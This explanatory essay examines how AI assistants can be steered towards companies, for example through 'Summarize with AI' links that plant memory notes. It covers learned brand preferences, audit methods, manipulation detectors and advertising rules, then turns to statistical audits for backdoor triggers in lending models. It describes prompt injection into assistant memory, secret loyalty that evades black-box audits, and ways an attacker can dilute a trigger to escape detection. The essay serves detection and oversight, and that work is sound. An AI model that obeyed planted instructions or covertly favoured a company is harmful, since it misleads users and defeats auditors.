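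## AI assistants steered towards particular companies

A bank can catch an altered credit model by comparing the running version with the approved one. That check is less useful for AI assistants, because many also use notes saved from the user's earlier conversations. A stranger who adds a note to that memory can bias the advice without changing the model. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary companies were trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons.

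### Instructions hidden in a button

Most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with a message already filled in. A website can use such a link honestly, to give readers a summary of an article. The companies in Microsoft's report added a second request to the message, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A reader who clicks the link gets the summary and may never notice the second request.

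If the assistant obeys, it saves the request alongside the user's real preferences. If the user asks three weeks later which accounting software to buy, the assistant reads its saved notes together with the question and treats the planted request as the user's own preference.

The researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were meant to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that let companies add such buttons to a website without technical skill.

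The figure of 50 is the number of different wordings, so it doesn't measure clicks or how many people the prompts reached. It probably also excludes companies whose buttons appeared on web pages but not in emails.

### A change to the memory, not the model

Write $q$ for the user's question, $m$ for the saved notes and $f$ for the model. The assistant's answer is $f(q,m)$. A planted note changes only the notes:

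$$f(q,m)\;\longrightarrow\;f(q,m')$$

A backdoor would replace $f$ itself and expose everyone who used the model. A planted note leaves other users' $m$ unchanged, so they get the same answers as before. Deleting the note removes the instruction without any retraining. An auditor would find nothing wrong by inspecting the model or by asking for recommendations from a new account.

The note skews the assistant's answers to every question the affected user asks about its topic, unlike the title triggers in the laboratory's shop recommenders. It usually favours the company that planted it, but Microsoft points out that others could benefit too. An assistant that treats a whole website as reliable may also rely on comments that strangers post there.

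### Did the notes change anyone's advice?

Microsoft used a fictional website to show that one click could add a note to an assistant's saved memories, but it did not measure whether later answers changed. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier, are hypothetical. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

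The report is therefore strong evidence that companies tried to plant notes, but only weakly supports the idea that they gained from it. Many of the notes described a company as a good source of information, which might lead an assistant to cite the company's blog more often without recommending its products.

The evidence about ordinary recommendations is better. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed volunteers who shared both their browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it, they became 4.3 percentage points more likely to search Google for the brand and 2.4 points more likely to visit its website. Passing mentions had less than half the effect. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that recommendations matter.

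If those figures also hold for planted notes, 1,000 extra recommendations would bring a company about 24 extra visitors. That gain is small, but the button costs almost nothing.

### Blocking and removing planted notes

Microsoft says it filters out known patterns of injected instructions, separates the user's instructions from outside content, lets users see and delete saved memories, and monitors for new attacks. The separation probably works better against text hidden in a document than against these links, because a link puts its text where the user's own message goes. An assistant could address this by asking the user before saving anything from a message that arrived through a link.

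Users can check where a button leads before they click it, and look through their saved memories for entries they don't recognise. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation. The list of saved memories is more reliable evidence, since the assistant's explanation might leave out such an entry.

Microsoft published searches that organisations can run on emails, Teams messages and clicked links to find URLs that open an assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". These searches should find the prompts now in circulation, but a keyword search will always miss some wordings.

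### Brands that models already prefer

An assistant with an empty memory can still favour particular brands. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to choose from ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. All ten had the same price, star rating, number of reviews and description. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas a model that ignored names would have picked it about 10% of the time.

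This preference mostly disappeared once the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one in fewer than 5% of trials. On average, an invented brand needed only 0.075 extra stars, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews to be chosen half the time. Chu and Hou got similar results with USB cables and batteries.

The results behind the average vary widely between models. The table shows how often an invented brand beat the real one after a single change to its listing. With identical listings, the invented brand won about 4% of the time.

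| Change to the invented brand's listing | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rating advantage tested | 22% | 92% | 83% |
| Claims of expert or clinical evidence | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Praise from other customers | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Claims of limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% |

The clinical evidence was made up, so a seller who used it would be manipulating the model's recommendations without tampering with the model itself. On average, this kind of language was worth as much as 0.17 extra stars. When one invented brand used it, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to about 20%. When all nine invented brands used it, the real brand's share recovered to 94%. Each seller gains by making the claim whatever its rivals do, but if they all make it, shoppers see nine false claims and the sellers' shares end up almost where they started.

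Chu and Hou also calculate that the brand name explained only 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4%. Those shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the products. In a real shop, where the top five moisturisers may all have between 4.5 and 4.7 stars, the name could explain a much larger share.

### Where the preferences come from

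A developer can unintentionally make a model favour certain brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, October 2026) tested 102 models with questions about 42 kinds of product. The models typically answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from the market leader to a smaller or more specialist brand, such as from Chrome to Firefox or from Delta to Singapore Airlines.

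To find out when this happens, Parikh used three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then learns from examples of good answers. The third stage, called preference optimisation, trains it to favour whichever of two answers to the same request is marked as better. The final stage rewards it for good results.

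Parikh gave each copy a short list containing both the brand that models usually name and the one they usually pick. The probability of choosing the usual pick over the usual name barely rose, or fell, in the second stage. In the third stage it rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models. (For one of the three, the answers that the model actually wrote changed only in the final stage, so the timing is less certain there.)

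The training data for the third stage contained almost no brands. Parikh searched one collection of 260,000 pairs for requests for advice about the 26 kinds of product. The better answer named the usual pick first only three times, and the worse answer only once. The change also affected choices other than brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model gave pesto a 5% chance after the first stage and 67% after the third, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

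Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the other AI models that judge which answers are better. In one of the three cases, GPT-4o alone had rated the answers, and training moved the new model's choices 8 points towards GPT-4o's preferred brands. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of 2 to 14 points, and Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If the explanation is right, a bias in one judging model could spread to every model trained on its ratings.

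### Asking the same question many times

One answer isn't enough to measure which brands an assistant favours, because an assistant's answers are partly random. Auditors usually ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each brand appears.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, tries to work out how many repetitions are enough. The measure is reliability, $G$, the share of the variation in average answers that reflects real differences between questions instead of chance. If $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between repeated answers to one question, and $n$ the number of repetitions, then

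$$G=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_r^2/n}$$

The auditor needs $n=4\sigma_r^2/\sigma_q^2$ repetitions to reach a reliability of 0.8. That means four repetitions if the two variances are equal, and 20 if the chance variance is five times larger. Żatuchin found that one or two repetitions were enough to measure the number of brands that assistants named in answer to 250 different questions. For five versions of a single question about gifts, reliability was only 0.27 after five repetitions, and the estimate was too uncertain to determine how many would be enough.

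An auditor who wants to compare two questions, such as the same request from a man and a woman, needs more repetitions. In simulations, five repetitions revealed even a large difference less than 20% of the time, and raising that chance to 80% took 15 to 25 repetitions. Żatuchin had earlier recommended fixed numbers of repetitions for all audits, but withdrew those numbers after finding that some of the results came from artificial data that had replaced the real files. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the method.

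Repeating a question doesn't help if its wording affects the answer more than chance does. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the lists of brands that OpenAI and Anthropic models recommended after searching the web. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five with three brands in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

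| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same question, same model | 0.50–0.61 |
| Same question, models from different companies | 0.33 |
| Reworded question, same model ("best CRM" and "top CRM") | 0.29 |
| Narrower question, same model ("CRM for a SaaS startup") | 0.14 |

A CRM is a program for managing customer relationships. Replacing "best" with "top" changed the list about as much as switching to another company's model did. Jack and colleagues, who work for Unusual, a company in this market, conclude that tracking a brand with a few fixed questions mostly measures which questions were chosen.

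This seems to contradict *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (March 2026), which reports that three assistants had stable preferences however the question was worded and whichever group the user belonged to. But that study looked mainly at which brands came up most often across all the questions on a topic, while Jack and colleagues compared whole lists. An assistant can have a steady favourite and still change the rest of its list each time. Another study from Unusual, *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), supports this explanation. When the researchers changed who seemed to be asking, the category leaders mostly stayed on the list, but among mid-sized brands up to 75% of the recommendations changed.

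A planted preference for a mid-sized brand would be harder to notice than one for a market leader, because the part of the list where mid-sized brands appear changes so much anyway.

### Planted or learned?

Suppose an assistant recommends one hotel chain in 36% of its answers. With 1,000 queries, an auditor can measure this share to within about three percentage points. The result would be strong evidence of interference if the auditor knew that an untampered version would recommend the chain 30% of the time. But untampered assistants from different developers might recommend it between 20% and 45% of the time. Another million queries would make the measurement more precise, but the auditor still wouldn't know how often an untampered version of this assistant would recommend the chain.

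Even an obvious preference for a company's own product may have an innocent cause. Parikh found that Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other developers' models recommended it in 15%. This looks like a constant skew in the owner's favour, but training a model to identify itself by name could produce the same result. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other developers' models did, which does not fit a general policy of self-promotion.

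An auditor could test whether an assistant keeps recommending a brand when rivals are much cheaper and better reviewed. The ordinary preferences that Chu and Hou measured usually gave way to better products, so a preference that persisted would need an explanation. A preference that persists only against slightly better rivals is weak evidence of planting, since Claude Sonnet stayed with the known brand in 78% of trials at the smallest rating advantage. The test would also miss a planted preference that only affected choices between nearly equal products, where ordinary preferences are strongest.

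Searching the training data for a brand's name won't settle the matter either, because Parikh's models changed which brands they favoured even though the data mentioned almost none. A better approach is to compare copies of the model saved before and after each training stage, then check who supplied the data and judging instructions for the stage where the preference appeared. That requires the developer's cooperation or a court order.

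### Detectors and false alarms

A regulator might instead want a tool that reads an assistant's answers and flags the manipulative ones. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether current AI models can do this. The researchers defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial manipulation, emotional manipulation and false claims of authority. They set up ordinary models to produce 4,000 answers, half of them manipulative, and had other models judge each one.

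The judges did fairly well when the researchers told them which kind of manipulation to look for. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Without that information, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. More advanced models were not consistently better. OpenAI's o3 missed 52%, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the clean answers. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% but missed 27%.

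These tests were easier than real auditing in two ways. The manipulation was overt and confined to a single answer, and half the answers contained it. If manipulation is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
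| Manipulated | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the answers is manipulated, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR is the share of manipulated answers that the detector catches and FPR is the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. For half the alarms to be right in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of clean answers. GPT-4.1's rate was more than a hundred times higher, even when it knew what to look for.

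Some detectors have done far better on a narrower task. In *IU-NLP at Touché*, Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to spot hidden adverts in chatbot answers. The classifiers scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, but they were tested on one known kind of advert in data prepared for a competition. When Srivastav and colleagues tested trained classifiers on topics that were not in their training data, the same type of score fell below 0.15 for several kinds of manipulation.

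Even a careful reading of an assistant's answer, such as "I'd pick Brooks", cannot show whether the model learned the preference by accident or somebody paid for it. Hidden favour is even harder to find when it applies only in certain situations. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that narrowly loyal models largely escaped audits from outside.

Looking at many answers together is more promising. Suppose all 100 manipulated answers in the example promote one hotel chain, and the 4,995 false alarms are spread evenly over 500 companies. The hotel chain would have about 100 alarms, compared with about 10 for each of the other companies. In practice, the false alarms would probably cluster around brands the model favours even without manipulation, so an investigator would still need to find out why the hotel chain had so many.

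### Rules on advertising in assistants

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for some US users. According to Chu and Hou, OpenAI labels the adverts, places them below the answer and says it generates the answer independently. The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that adverts are also moving into Google's Gemini. Labels make the promotion visible, but advertising gives the operator paying customers who would gain if the answers favoured them too.

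Most new American chatbot laws deal with problems other than steering users towards particular companies. Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, and nine of these laws take effect in 2027. Their main aims are to ensure users are told they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to crises and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. California has also restricted advertising in companion chatbots available to children, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

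The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems, but Srivastav and colleagues argue that regulators can't reliably enforce the ban while detection is this poor. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, the European Commission also planned to propose an act of that name in the last quarter of 2026. The act is meant to address problems including deceptive design and personalised practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

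Representative Seth Magaziner introduced a US bill on paid AI recommendations on 25 August 2026, according to *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026). It has not become law. The bill, the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require operators with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial deal has influenced an answer, including through a recommendation, a ranking or an omission. Users could ask whether a deal had affected any answer in their conversation. People harmed by a violation could sue for their losses or up to 1,000 dollars, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the award if the violation was deliberate.

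The bill would also require operators to keep an up-to-date register of every deal that influences their assistants' answers. This could be its most useful provision, because an investigator would no longer have to infer a payment from the answers alone. An operator could still hide a deal by leaving it out of the register, but the omission would itself break the law.

The rule on training data may be too broad. It would require an operator to disclose when it generated an answer using fine-tuning data that a third party had supplied or funded under a commercial deal. Such data can affect everything a model writes, so a developer that licensed an encyclopaedia for fine-tuning might have to put a notice on every answer, which users would soon learn to ignore.

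The bill would not cover much of the favouritism that researchers have found. A model's accidental bias towards Brooks involves no deal, and neither does a developer's model recommending the developer's own assistant. A company that plants a note through a "Summarize with AI" button pays the assistant's operator nothing, so the operator would have nothing to disclose.

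## What an audit of a lender's decisions can reveal

An auditor can compare a lender's decisions with whether borrowers repaid their loans. Recommendations have no standard as clear, since nobody can say for certain which running shoe an assistant should have recommended. Repayment records help most when the auditor knows which decisions to group together, and a rare trigger makes that hard to know.

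Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications in a year, 20,000 of them from a minority group. Without tampering, its model would approve 60% of applicants, both overall and within that group. A constant bias against the group might make the model reject 1,800 minority applicants it should have approved. A trigger might instead make it approve 200 applicants it should have rejected, all of whom applied through one broker.

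### Counting approvals

The trigger raises the overall approval rate from 60% to 60.2%. The rate would vary a little from year to year even with an unaltered model, because different people apply. The typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100{,}000}}\approx0.155\%$$

The rise is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one year in ten.

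Reading files at random isn't much better. A review of 500 applications has a 37% chance of containing none of the 200, since $(1-0.002)^{500}\approx0.37$. If the reviewers read only approved applications, the chance falls to 19%, but they would still have to recognise a bad approval.

To look for a skew against a group, auditors often start with the adverse impact ratio:

$$\text{AIR}=\frac{\text{approval rate in the protected group}}{\text{approval rate in the comparison group}}$$

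The skewed model approves 51% of minority applicants and 60% of the others, a ratio of 0.85. This passes the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from US employment regulation, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. It fails the stricter threshold of 0.90 that the law firm Relman Colfax used as independent monitor of Upstart, an online lending platform. To count a disparity, the firm also required the difference in approval rates to exceed two standard errors, and here it is about 23 standard errors.

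With this many applications, even a small skew can be statistically significant. If the model wrongly refused only 200 minority applicants, the ratio would be 0.98 and the difference 2.6 standard errors. Chance would be unlikely to explain the disparity, but it would be too small to fail either threshold. The trigger also changes 200 decisions, but if none of its users belongs to the minority, the ratio is 0.996 and the difference is well under one standard error.

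At Upstart, Relman Colfax found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in the first quarter of 2021, but not for any other group it tested. The public report leaves out the exact ratios. The firm says credit models often show such a disparity for at least one group, and stresses that the disparity doesn't prove a violation.

### Comparing similar applicants

Groups may have different approval rates because their finances differ. An auditor can allow for this with a regression, which estimates how much each fact about an applicant changes the chance of approval:

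$$\text{chance of approval}=a+b_1(\text{income})+b_2(\text{missed payments})+\dots+c\,(\text{group})$$

If $c$ is $-0.05$, members of the group are five percentage points less likely to be approved than other people with the same income and payment record.

An audit's result depends on which facts the auditor includes. Leaving out a factor the lender legitimately uses can make a fair lender look biased or a biased one look fair, and online lenders may use thousands of variables. Including too much can also hide a bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender refuses certain neighbourhoods in order to refuse the people who live there. A regression that controls for neighbourhood would find no discrimination. Relman Colfax left credit factors out of its ratios for a similar reason. A risk score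 may have a good business justification, but a different score might work just as well and cause less disparity.

A regression could expose the trigger if the auditor already suspected the broker. If it predicted a 10% chance of approval for each of the 200 applicants, the auditor would expect 20 approvals but find 200. Like a scorecard, this regression can't reproduce a three-answer trigger, so its predictions wouldn't account for the extra approvals.

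Comparing matched pairs is more direct. The auditor finds two applicants who are alike in every relevant way except one and checks whether they received the same decision. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) made a similar comparison between groups after complaints that the card's underwriting discriminated against women. According to *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, the regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes. This is good evidence that the lender treated similar people alike, but it doesn't show whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage.

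An auditor could search for a trigger by listing approved applicants whose closest financial matches were nearly all refused. The list would include the 200 applicants, but also many honest ones who scored just above the cut-off.

### Why default rates can mislead

If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the members it approves should be unusually likely to repay. A lower default rate among a group's approved borrowers might therefore reveal discrimination against that group, and a higher rate might reveal favour. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why this reasoning can fail.

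Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. In one group, half of the approved borrowers have a 99% chance and half have a 91% chance, so 95% repay. In another group, a fifth have a 99% chance and the rest have a 91% chance, so 92.6% repay. The lender applied the same rule to both groups, but their repayment rates differ because each rate is an average over all approved borrowers, including many well above the cut-off.

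A better test compares default rates only among borrowers who barely qualified. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimate that 6.9% of minority borrowers in this group defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others. They treat these rates as approximately equal and find no evidence of bias in the bank's approvals. Outsiders have difficulty identifying these borrowers, though, because they usually can't see how close each one came to being refused.

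*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a simpler solution, which is to require two tests to agree. The paper proves that if a group has a lower approval rate and its approved members repay more often, the lender is holding that group to a higher standard. The proof assumes that as the chance of repayment rises, the share of applicants who belong to the group either keeps rising or keeps falling.

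The assumption can fail when a lender finds it easier to tell good risks from bad in one group than in the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's invented examples, a lender applies the same standard to both groups but approves 38% of one and 50% of the other. Of the approved borrowers, 67% in the first group and 62% in the second repay. Both tests wrongly point to discrimination. Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on data from lending, education and criminal justice, and found that it held approximately.

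The same logic works in reverse for a favoured party. The lender approves all 200 of the triggered applications, against 60% of applications overall, and these borrowers default far more often than others. The high approval rate alone could mean that a broker sends unusually good applicants, and the high default rate alone could mean that the broker works in an area that has just lost a large employer. But good applicants wouldn't default more often, and a local recession wouldn't raise the approval rate.

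### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The researchers had unusually good access to the lender's data, with each borrower's monthly repayments and every variable in the risk model, but the platform withheld the model's scores.

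Coots and colleagues compared profits instead of default rates. A lender can charge risky borrowers more interest, so if it judges risk correctly, its loans to different groups should earn similar returns. They measured profit by the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate that makes the repayments worth exactly the amount lent. For example, a $1,000 loan repaid with a single payment of $1,080 a year later returns 8%.

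| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

A lower return suggests that the platform charged a group too little for its risk. By this measure, the pricing favoured Black borrowers and men.

Coots and colleagues then tested two other explanations. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer groups, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest, and the platform had aimed for higher returns on their loans. The difference might also have arisen because some groups were better at turning down bad offers, but the pattern remained when the researchers estimated what returns would have been if everyone had accepted the first offer.

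The most likely cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same variables, which underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Because the substitute might have been flawed, they also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate, which should reflect the platform's real scores. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

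This skew can arise without tampering. The model didn't use race or gender, and its variables may have left out something that affects repayment. Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected the errors, but US law forbids lenders to use them. A constant skew in a lender's results is therefore weak evidence of tampering, even when measured accurately.

The audit covers only the pricing of loans that the platform made, so it can't show whether the platform refused people unfairly. The researchers also had to rely on estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, and of gender based on first names. Such estimates can understate racial disparities.

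A comparison of profits between large groups would also miss the 200 triggered loans. If each extra default cost the hypothetical lender 60% of an average loan, these losses would total about 0.05% of the money it had lent.

### Grouping the defaults

Suppose ordinary loans from the invented lender default 5% of the time and triggered ones 30% of the time. The 200 triggered loans then produce 60 defaults instead of 10. The 50 extra defaults are hard to see among the lender's other 3,000 or so, but easy to see among the loans of the broker who sent the triggered ones.

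| Loans the auditor examines | Number | Defaults expected | Defaults found | Standard errors above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approved loans | 60,200 | 3,010 | 3,060 | 0.9 |
| Broker who sent only triggered loans | 200 | 10 | 60 | 16 |
| Broker who also sent 1,800 ordinary loans | 2,000 | 100 | 150 | 5.1 |
| Broker who also sent 4,800 ordinary loans | 5,000 | 250 | 300 | 3.2 |

An auditor who doesn't suspect the broker has to check many groups of loans, such as those for every branch, employer and postcode, and some will look alarming by chance. A simple correction divides the usual 5% risk of a false alarm among all the groups. With 10,000 groups, the auditor flags one only if chance would produce its result less than once in 200,000 tries. A group of 200 loans needs at least 27 defaults to be flagged, and the broker's has 60.

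The auditor could also search for the trigger itself. If an application has 60 fields with ten possible answers each, there are about 34 million combinations of three answers. Correcting for that many comparisons raises the requirement only to 34 defaults in a group of 200. A fixed trigger, such as a particular loan amount, term and time at an address, would stand out. The search would fail against Snoogle's loan scheme, in which every customer changes different digits.

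An attacker can easily weaken this test by mixing triggered loans with ordinary ones, as two of the brokers in the table did. The correction for 10,000 groupings requires a result about 4.4 standard errors above the expected number, so a broker who added about 2,500 ordinary loans to the triggered ones would escape detection. Honest differences between brokers make hiding even easier. If brokers' true default rates typically vary by two percentage points, the broker with 2,000 loans is only 1.2 standard errors above normal, while the one with 200 is still about ten standard errors above.

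The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) groups defaults by lender for mortgages insured by its Federal Housing Administration. HUD's *Single Family Neighborhood Watch* (2024) describes a "compare ratio", which divides a lender's rate of serious delinquencies and insurance claims by the rate for all insured loans in the same area. In HUD's example, a lender with a rate of 1.47% in an area with a rate of 2.33% has a compare ratio of 63%.

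Every quarter, HUD checks loans from the past 24 months. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it can stop a lender from approving insured mortgages in an area if the lender's default and claim rate is more than twice the area's and also above the national rate. National Mortgage Professional's *HUD Curbs EPM's FHA Underwriting In Four Jurisdictions* (2025) reports that one lender, EPM, had a compare ratio (its rate as a percentage of the area's) of 347% in September 2025. HUD's *Credit Watch Termination Initiative; Terminations of Direct Endorsement (DE) Approval* records that HUD withdrew approval from three lenders across ten areas in May and June 2026.

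These notices give high default rates as the reason and don't allege that anyone tampered with a model. A grouped test shows where to look but doesn't identify the cause, so HUD requires a lender that wants its approval back to hire an independent accountant to find it.

A limit of 200% is also a cruder test than counting standard errors. The invented broker with 2,000 loans has a ratio of 150% and would pass, although 50 extra defaults among that many loans would almost never happen by chance. A lender with 20 loans and a normal 5% risk of default would exceed 200% by chance about 7.5% of the time. HUD lets lenders present mitigating facts before it makes a final decision, which should help catch such false alarms.

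### What a challenger model adds

An auditor with a challenger model doesn't have to wait for defaults. Suppose the challenger would decline all 200 triggered applicants, but its decisions also differ from the deployed model's on 3,000 honest applications. The 200 then make up 6.25% of the 3,200 flagged files, compared with 0.2% of all applications. A random sample of 50 flagged files has a 96% chance of including at least one triggered application.

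The auditor can narrow the list further by leaving out cases that the deployed model refused and the challenger would approve, since these can't be unearned approvals. If half of the honest disagreements are of this kind, 1,700 cases remain, of which 200, or 12%, are unearned approvals. If the lender works with 300 brokers, the 1,500 remaining honest disagreements come to about five per broker, while the corrupt broker has about 205. The auditor could see this pattern as soon as the lender had made the decisions.

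Two equally good models can disagree about many people. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) uses 100,000 applicants to compare Upstart's model with alternatives built to reduce the disparity for Black applicants. One alternative predicted default essentially as well but would have increased the number of people taking out loans by an estimated 3.7%.

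Deciding whether two models are equally good can also be hard. In a separate experiment, Relman Colfax trained a baseline and an alternative on older loans. The alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The firm argued that an alternative is good enough if its accuracy is within the normal uncertainty around the existing model's accuracy. Upstart replied that this standard would make its models unacceptably less accurate, and they still disagreed when Relman Colfax's final report (2024) came out.

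For an auditor looking for a trigger, the challenger's independence matters more than a small difference in accuracy. A challenger trained on the same poisoned records could learn the same trigger and approve all 200 applicants. Training it on records taken directly from the payment ledger would remove any false labels. A plain scorecard would also be useful because it would be unlikely to learn the trigger. Its decisions would differ from the deployed model's for a larger number of honest applicants, but those applicants should be spread across many brokers.

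The invented case suggests that different kinds of tampering need different tests. Approval ratios, regressions and profit comparisons work well for detecting a constant skew against a known group, because the skew affects decisions throughout the group, but they are nearly useless against a rare trigger. To find a trigger, an auditor needs either a way of grouping applicants that puts the trigger's users together or a challenger model that would have refused them.

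### Evidence left by using a backdoor

Proofs show that no practical test of a model can find certain backdoors, but they don't cover the records created when people use the model. A backdoor does harm only when someone uses it, and each use leaves a decision in the lender's files. Some uses leave much more evidence.

A lender can check where it sent the loan money, and the 200 borrowers may share bank accounts, phone numbers, addresses or employers. Whoever holds the secret probably wants to be paid too. If the broker charges each applicant $500, somebody receives $100,000 that honest brokerage doesn't explain, but the lender would usually need the police or a court to trace those fees.

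The timing of approvals can also be evidence of a backdoor. The broker's approval rate might jump in the week after a model update. Some applicants might be refused, then approved a few days later with the same finances and a slightly different loan amount. This will also happen to a few honest applicants near the cut-off. But if 150 people with very poor credit all succeed on their second attempt through the same broker, the lender has a strong reason to investigate, even if every one of them is still making payments.

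The backdoor is much easier to study once investigators have a real application that triggered it. They can copy the application, change one answer at a time and run each copy through the model. If changing the loan amount by a dollar turns an approval into a refusal for someone with a very poor payment record, they have probably found part of the trigger. Before anyone used the backdoor, they would have had to guess all three answers in the trigger. If the backdoor uses a signature, an investigator who obtains the supplier's code can run its signature check on every stored application. This would identify all of Snoogle's customers, provided the bank had kept the exact digits they submitted.

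A bribed loan officer, a group of applicants with forged payslips or a broker who had discovered a natural weakness in the model could produce much the same pattern as a backdoor. Rerunning the approved version of the model helps to distinguish these explanations. If that version refuses the 200, somebody interfered after the model was approved, either with the running model or with the decisions themselves. If it accepts them, the cause lies in the approved version or in the information on the applications.

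### When the audit fails

Most loans that default do so months or years after the decision. This delay matters less when the bad loans are concentrated. After a quarter of the eventual defaults had occurred, the broker with 200 triggered loans would have about 15, where the auditor expected two or three. That excess would already be statistically significant after correcting for 10,000 groupings. The auditor would have to wait much longer to detect the broker with 2,000 loans, who might have closed the business by then.

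Rare use of the trigger is a more serious obstacle. If only 20 people use it, about six will default, compared with one expected. Six or more defaults would occur by chance in about one in 3,000 groups of that size, so an auditor who tries 10,000 such groupings should expect about three false alarms. An attacker can get a similar advantage by spreading 200 uses across 20 brokers, since each would have three defaults among ten triggered loans, too few to stand out. One corrupt approval of a very large loan would leave no statistical pattern.

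The borrowers might also repay. Someone who uses a backdoor because they have no documented income may be able to make the payments. The lender has still taken a risk it didn't agree to, but no test based on defaults will find it, though a challenger model might flag the loan.

Refusals are harder to audit than approvals, because a lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. Relman Colfax notes that Upstart's training data had this gap, so if an earlier model wrongly rated someone as risky, training later models on that data couldn't correct the mistake. A trigger that made the model refuse a rival's employees, for example, would produce no defaults for an auditor to examine. A lender could fill part of the gap by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally decline, but it would lose money on many of those loans.

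Most of these tests depend on good records. For each decision, the auditor needs the application exactly as the lender received it, along with the score, cut-off, model version, broker and time of the decision. The lender also has to record when staff overrule the model, or an auditor can't distinguish a triggered approval from a manual one. In a Massachusetts settlement, a student-loan company was accused of letting underwriters override its models without controls, according to the National Law Review.

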